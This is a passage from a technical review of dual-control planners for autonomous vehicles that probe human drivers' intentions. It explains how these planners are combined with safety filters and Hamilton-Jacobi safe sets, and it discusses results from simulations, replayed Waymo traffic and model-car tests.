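Sadigh and colleagues ran a small user study as part of their 2016 work and found that active probing gave better estimates of real drivers than passive observation. Later evidence about people is mostly indirect.

Human drivers seem to probe each other. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) fitted a model of lane changing to recorded highway traffic. The model includes a reward for actions that draw out the other driver's preferences. For lane changes that drivers had to make, the full model's error in predicting the final position on test data was 1.463 meters, compared with 1.574 meters without this reward and 1.715 meters without any of the model's communication terms. The weight on the reward averaged close to zero and varied widely between drivers, so a robot that probes may seem normal to some people and odd to others.

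*Dual Control for Interactive Autonomous Merging with Model Predictive Diffusion* (2025) reports a test on model cars in which a human operator followed a script, opening a gap in front of a "friendly" car if and only if the robot tried to merge there. Two probing planners completed the merge within 15 meters in every trial but used more control effort. A planner without active learning could merge only if it happened to be next to the friendly car. The experiment shows that probing works on physical vehicles when the other driver reacts as expected, but it can't show how often drivers would react that way.

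Probing may also matter less in crowds. *Internal State Estimation in Groups via Active Information Gathering* (2025) reports that in simulations with up to 100 people, a passive robot's estimates improved as the crowd grew, until they were only marginally worse than a probing robot's. People in a dense crowd constantly react to each other, which gives a passive robot plenty to observe.

The most worrying results for a probing planner come from repeated encounters. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, had 11 people interact with a drone and 20 people drive a simulated car beside an autonomous one, over more than 25 interactions. Existing methods for influencing people worked at first, then lost their effect as participants learned to avoid or ignore the robot. Those methods aim to change people's behavior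 rather than learn their intent, but on the road both can involve the same maneuver.

ID-SMPC would have trouble with such a change because it doesn't model its own effect on people's intentions. A driver who has learned that a nudging car will back off might hold course on purpose, and the planner could mistake this for distraction. Sagheb and colleagues had their robot learn how each person's strategy shifted in response to its actions, and it kept its influence on people across repeated encounters better than the earlier methods did.

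## How probing is combined with a safety filter

The heavy penalty for collisions in the 2022 version of ID-SMPC is a soft constraint. Soft constraints are easy to add, and they ensure that the optimizer can always return some plan, even when every plan is dangerous. But they can't guarantee that the robot will stay out of the forbidden states, as Hu and Fisac acknowledged.

Hu and Fisac named two stronger options, chance constraints and safety filters, and left formal guarantees to later work. A chance constraint caps the probability of a forbidden state, for example at 1 in 1,000. A safety filter, also called shielding, replaces the planned action with a safe fallback when the plan could lead out of a safe set. Hu and colleagues chose a filter for the longer version because a robot that satisfies a chance constraint can still crash when a person does something unlikely.

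### The safe set and the fallback

A safety filter needs a precise definition of an accident. For highway driving, *SHARP* (Hu, Nakamura and Fisac, 2021) defines an accident as any state in which the two cars are less than 5.5 meters apart lengthwise and less than 2 meters apart sideways, or in which the robot is over the edge of the road. These states make up the failure set.

A safety filter has to check more than whether the next step avoids the failure set, because a car that hasn't crashed may already be unable to avoid crashing. For example, a car heading toward a stopped truck at 20 meters per second, with no room to swerve and a maximum braking rate of 5 meters per second squared, needs 40 meters to stop. If it is still going that fast 39 meters from the truck, it will crash even if it brakes as hard as it can.

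The safe set, Ω, leaves out such states. It has no overlap with the failure set, and it comes with a fallback policy πˢ that can keep the cars inside Ω indefinitely. The fallback must work whatever the other driver does, within the physical limits of their car, and whatever disturbances occur, within fixed bounds. The filter then follows a simple rule at every step:

- if no possible reaction or disturbance could take the next state out of Ω, carry out the planned action;
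- otherwise, carry out πˢ(x), the fallback action for the current state x.

The car approaching the truck covers 4 meters in each 0.2-second step. If it is 45 meters away, holding its speed for one step would leave it 41 meters away, so the filter lets it continue. If it is 43 meters away, it would end up 39 meters away, so the filter brakes.

A moving car makes the safe set much harder to compute. Hu, Nakamura and Fisac used Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, which models the drive as a game against an opponent trying to cause an accident. The safe set contains the states from which the robot can avoid an accident whatever the opponent does.

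### Why a filter gets in the way of probing

The filter does not use the robot's beliefs about the driver. Even if the robot is 99% sure that a driver will make room, the filter blocks any action that would be dangerous if the driver swerved toward the robot. The fallback is also a last resort, which engineers typically design without considering travel time, comfort or energy use, so it may brake hard or turn sharply.

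Probing makes such interventions more likely, because the robot often has to move closer to a person to learn anything. In the earlier overtaking example, a nudge was worthwhile if it added less than 4 to the expected penalty. Suppose a bold nudge adds a penalty of 1 but has a 20% chance of triggering an emergency maneuver with a penalty of 20. It adds 5 on average, so the car would do better to stay behind. A gentler nudge with a penalty of 2 and a 5% chance of the same maneuver adds 3 on average, so it is worth making if it reveals as much. A planner that doesn't account for the filter would choose the bold nudge, because 1 is less than 2.

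Shielding-aware robust planning (SHARP) addresses this problem by including the filter's rule in the planning problem. The planner predicts the action the robot would actually take, including any emergency maneuver, and accounts for its effect on performance. Hu, Nakamura and Fisac found that SHARP improved driving performance by at least 16% on average over a planner that had the same filter but did not anticipate its interventions. Adding a penalty to the other planner for getting close to people was less effective than SHARP at preventing unnecessary interventions, and it could interfere with the driving task.

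To plan in real time, SHARP assumed that people do not react to the robot. Its solving time averaged 60 milliseconds, but the assumption ruled out probing. Hu, Nakamura and Fisac suggested dual control as a way to include people's reactions.

### Anticipating the filter inside the tree

IDSMPC-SHARP combines the two planners. Hu and colleagues put an approximation of the filter's rule into the scenario tree. They could not use the exact rule because it switches abruptly from one action to another, and their solver works by making small improvements to a plan.

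At the start of each planning cycle, the planner goes through the tree from the previous cycle. It simulates one step from each node and marks the nodes where the next state would leave the safe set. At the corresponding nodes of the new tree, it replaces the curved edge of the safe set with a flat one and adds a constraint:

h(x′) ≥ (1 − γ) h(x)

Here h measures how far inside the flat edge the state lies, x′ is the next state, and γ is a setting greater than 0 and at most 1. If γ is 0.25, a 4-meter margin can shrink to no less than 3 meters in one step and 2.25 meters in two. The robot can still approach the edge, but it must do so more slowly as the margin shrinks.

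The constraint allows for the worst disturbance within the bounds, but it uses the driver's predicted reaction to the robot's actions rather than the worst one. The planner therefore no longer assumes that people ignore the robot. It can plan a closer approach in a branch where the driver is likely to make room than in one where the driver is distracted.

This constraint exists only to make driving more efficient. It may be wrong about when the filter will step in. When no action within the car's limits can satisfy it, Hu and colleagues suggest relaxing it, as with other soft constraints. Neither problem affects the safety guarantee, because the real filter still checks the first action of the finished plan against the full safe set and the worst possible reaction.

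*DualShield* (2026) describes another driving planner that uses one safety analysis both to guide the plan and to override it. The "dual" in its name refers to those two uses, not to dual control. The analysis must be computed in advance, and the planner's developers hope to replace this step with values the system learns as it drives.

### What the safety theorem guarantees

Hu and colleagues prove that if the robot and the people around it start in the safe set, they stay there as long as the filter is running. The filter allows a planned action only if no permitted reaction or disturbance can take the next state out of the set. Otherwise it uses the fallback, which keeps the state inside. The next state is therefore also in the safe set, so the same argument applies to the step after it.

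The safety guarantee comes from the filter and doesn't depend on how the robot plans or what it learns about the driver. It would hold even if the planner chose actions at random or had a completely wrong model of the driver. Learning can still make the drive more efficient and reduce the need for emergency maneuvers.

The guarantee does depend on several conditions:

- **Starting in the safe set.** If a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, a car may already be outside the safe set when it first detects them.
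- **Bounded actions and disturbances.** The planner models disturbances as Gaussian, which allows arbitrarily large ones, so Hu and colleagues had to add a separate assumption that they are bounded.
- **Accurate observation.** The robot must know the positions and speeds of everyone involved. Hu and colleagues call this "often unrealistic". If the robot misjudges a gap by half a meter, the filter could allow an action that it should block.

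The theorem also takes the safe set and the fallback as given. An error in computing either one, or in the model of how the vehicles move, would undermine the guarantee.

### Simulations and recorded traffic

Hu and colleagues ran IDSMPC-SHARP 50 times on the highway and 50 times at the pedestrian crossing, and it had no collisions. Its average driving cost was lower than that of the safest ID-SMPC design without a filter, by 19% on the highway (1.30 compared with 1.61) and 25% at the crossing (1.25 compared with 1.67). Both differences were statistically significant (p < 0.001).

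The comparison doesn't show how much of this improvement came from anticipating the filter, because the better-performing planner also had the filter. An unfiltered planner can avoid collisions only by being cautious throughout the drive, while a filtered one can rely on the fallback in rare emergencies. Hu and colleagues had tuned the unfiltered highway design until it also had no collisions in 50 runs, but that result is consistent with a true collision rate of up to about 6%, and no theorem guarantees its safety.

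A test with recorded traffic gives a cleaner comparison, because every planner had a filter. Hu and colleagues replayed 50 human driving trajectories from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset in the highway scene. None of the trials ended in a collision.

| Planner, with a safety filter | Driving cost |
|---|---|
| IDSMPC-SHARP | 1.09 |
| ID-SMPC | 1.35 |
| Explicit dual | 1.57 |
| Non-dual tree | 1.81 |
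| Game-based | 1.86 |
| Certainty-equivalent | 1.89 |

(Hu and colleagues call these figures averages, but the caption of their plot describes the same marks as medians.)

The ranking fits Hu and colleagues' hypotheses, but the evidence is weaker than in the simulations. ID-SMPC clearly did better than the non-dual tree (p = 0.003), but its lead over explicit dual control could easily be due to chance (p = 0.123). The benefit of anticipating the filter had a p-value of 0.024, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05 but would miss a threshold adjusted for three comparisons. They describe this result as falling short of significance.

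Hu and colleagues say the results are weaker because a replayed driver cannot react. The recording continues the same way whether the robot nudges, brakes or hangs back, so planners that account for reactions lose much of their advantage.

Probing could help even with these recorded drivers, possibly because a driver who holds course beside the robot also reveals something about their intent. But the recordings can't show how the original drivers would have responded to a nudge, so the test provides little evidence about probing real people.

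### Model cars on a track

The hardware tests used two one-tenth-scale cars on a Honda Research Institute track in San Jose. The robot had to overtake the other car, which Hu and colleagues had programmed to make way by changing lanes, with some probability and after a delay, once the robot came close enough. They varied the probability, the delay and how strongly the other car avoided collisions. The other car's program used nothing from the robot's prediction model, so these tests avoided a weakness of the 2022 tests, in which the simulated people matched the planner's model.

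There were five trials for each of five planners, all running at 10 Hz with the same type of filter. One planner, the oracle, received the other car's plans directly and so had nothing to infer. In a set of representative trials with the same settings for the other car, the planners behaved quite differently:

- IDSMPC-SHARP recognized that the other car would yield and overtook it cleanly, about as well as the oracle.
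- ID-SMPC, which probed without anticipating the filter, came too close, triggered an emergency maneuver and wobbled.
- The non-dual version of SHARP anticipated the filter but never found out that the other car would yield, so it didn't overtake.
- The certainty-equivalent version of SHARP was slow to recognize that the other car was making way and turned unnecessarily toward the outer lane.

The non-dual planner's results also show how learning can help a robot work with its safety filter. Even the planner's most cautious design sometimes scored poorly on safety. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the planner's uncertainty about the other car, which kept it from predicting when the filter would intervene.

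All 25 trials were safe by the stated rules because the cars never touched and the robot kept at least one wheel on or inside the edge of the track. The filter used stricter limits to allow for modeling errors and communication delays. Hu and colleagues measured violations of those limits with a safety index, which was above zero in almost every trial. The cars therefore seem to have left the set that, in theory, they should never leave, and the extra margin helped keep the trials safe.

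The setup also made observation easier than it would be on a road. Each car located itself with a laser scanner and sent its position to the other, so the robot did not have to detect the other car with its own sensors. Five trials per planner are enough to show that the system works on physical vehicles, but too few to estimate how often it would fail.

### Filters that take learning into account

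The filter in IDSMPC-SHARP does not become less strict as the robot learns. Even after following a courteous driver for an hour, the robot would still have to guard against that driver swerving into it at any moment.

*Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) includes the robot's beliefs in the safety analysis. Hu and colleagues describe it as a zero-sum game in belief space, in which one side tries to keep the robot safe and the other tries to make it fail. Since the robot's belief is part of the game's state, the same position on the road could be safe for a robot that knows what a driver intends and unsafe for one that doesn't. Accounting for belief could make a filter less restrictive, but if the filter dismisses an action because the robot believes the driver won't take it, the safety guarantee depends on that belief being right. Hu and colleagues also mention this work as a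 possible way to handle imperfect observations.

Another approach is to check that a probe is safe before starting it. In *A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration*, Naveed, Agrawal and Panagou (2025) proposed that a robot should explore only when doing so brings a verifiable improvement without compromising safety. Naveed, Singh and colleagues (2026) presented the full method in *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration*. The method deals with unknown physical quantities, such as air resistance and tire grip, rather than people's intentions.

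Their planner, Dual-gatekeeper, generates several exploratory plans and pairs each with a backup plan. It rejects a pair if either plan fails a safety check or if the exploratory plan's predicted extra cost exceeds what is left of a fixed budget. It then picks the remaining plan with the largest predicted reduction in uncertainty, favoring earlier reductions. If none remain, the robot uses a backup or continues with its previous plan.

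This method is closer to explicit than to implicit dual control, because gaining information is itself one of the planner's goals. The budget limits how much the robot can give up for information that turns out to be useless. Naveed and colleagues tested the method on a simulated drone with unknown air resistance. The table gives the cost of each flight as a percentage of the cost without learning.

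| Scene | Passive learning | Weighted information bonus | Dual-gatekeeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.9 | 91.3 | 64.1 |
| 2 | 78.2 | 81.5 | 77.7 |
| 3 | 78.2 | 80.8 | 77.2 |

The drone with the information bonus learned the most in every scene but flew less efficiently than the drone that learned passively. Hu and Fisac saw this weakness in explicit dual control. Dual-gatekeeper had the lowest cost in every scene, although its lead over passive learning was about one percentage point or less in two of the three. It used none of its exploration budget in the first scene, 6% in the second and less than 1% in the third. The budget limits only the predicted cost of exploring, so the actual cost could be higher.

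This guarantee would be hard to extend to people. Naveed and colleagues assume that the unknown quantities stay constant and lie within a known range, so that each measurement can narrow the range without excluding the true value. But a driver's intentions can change during a maneuver, possibly because of the probe itself. The range the robot narrowed by watching the driver a few seconds earlier might then no longer contain the true value, and a safety check based on it could approve a dangerous move.
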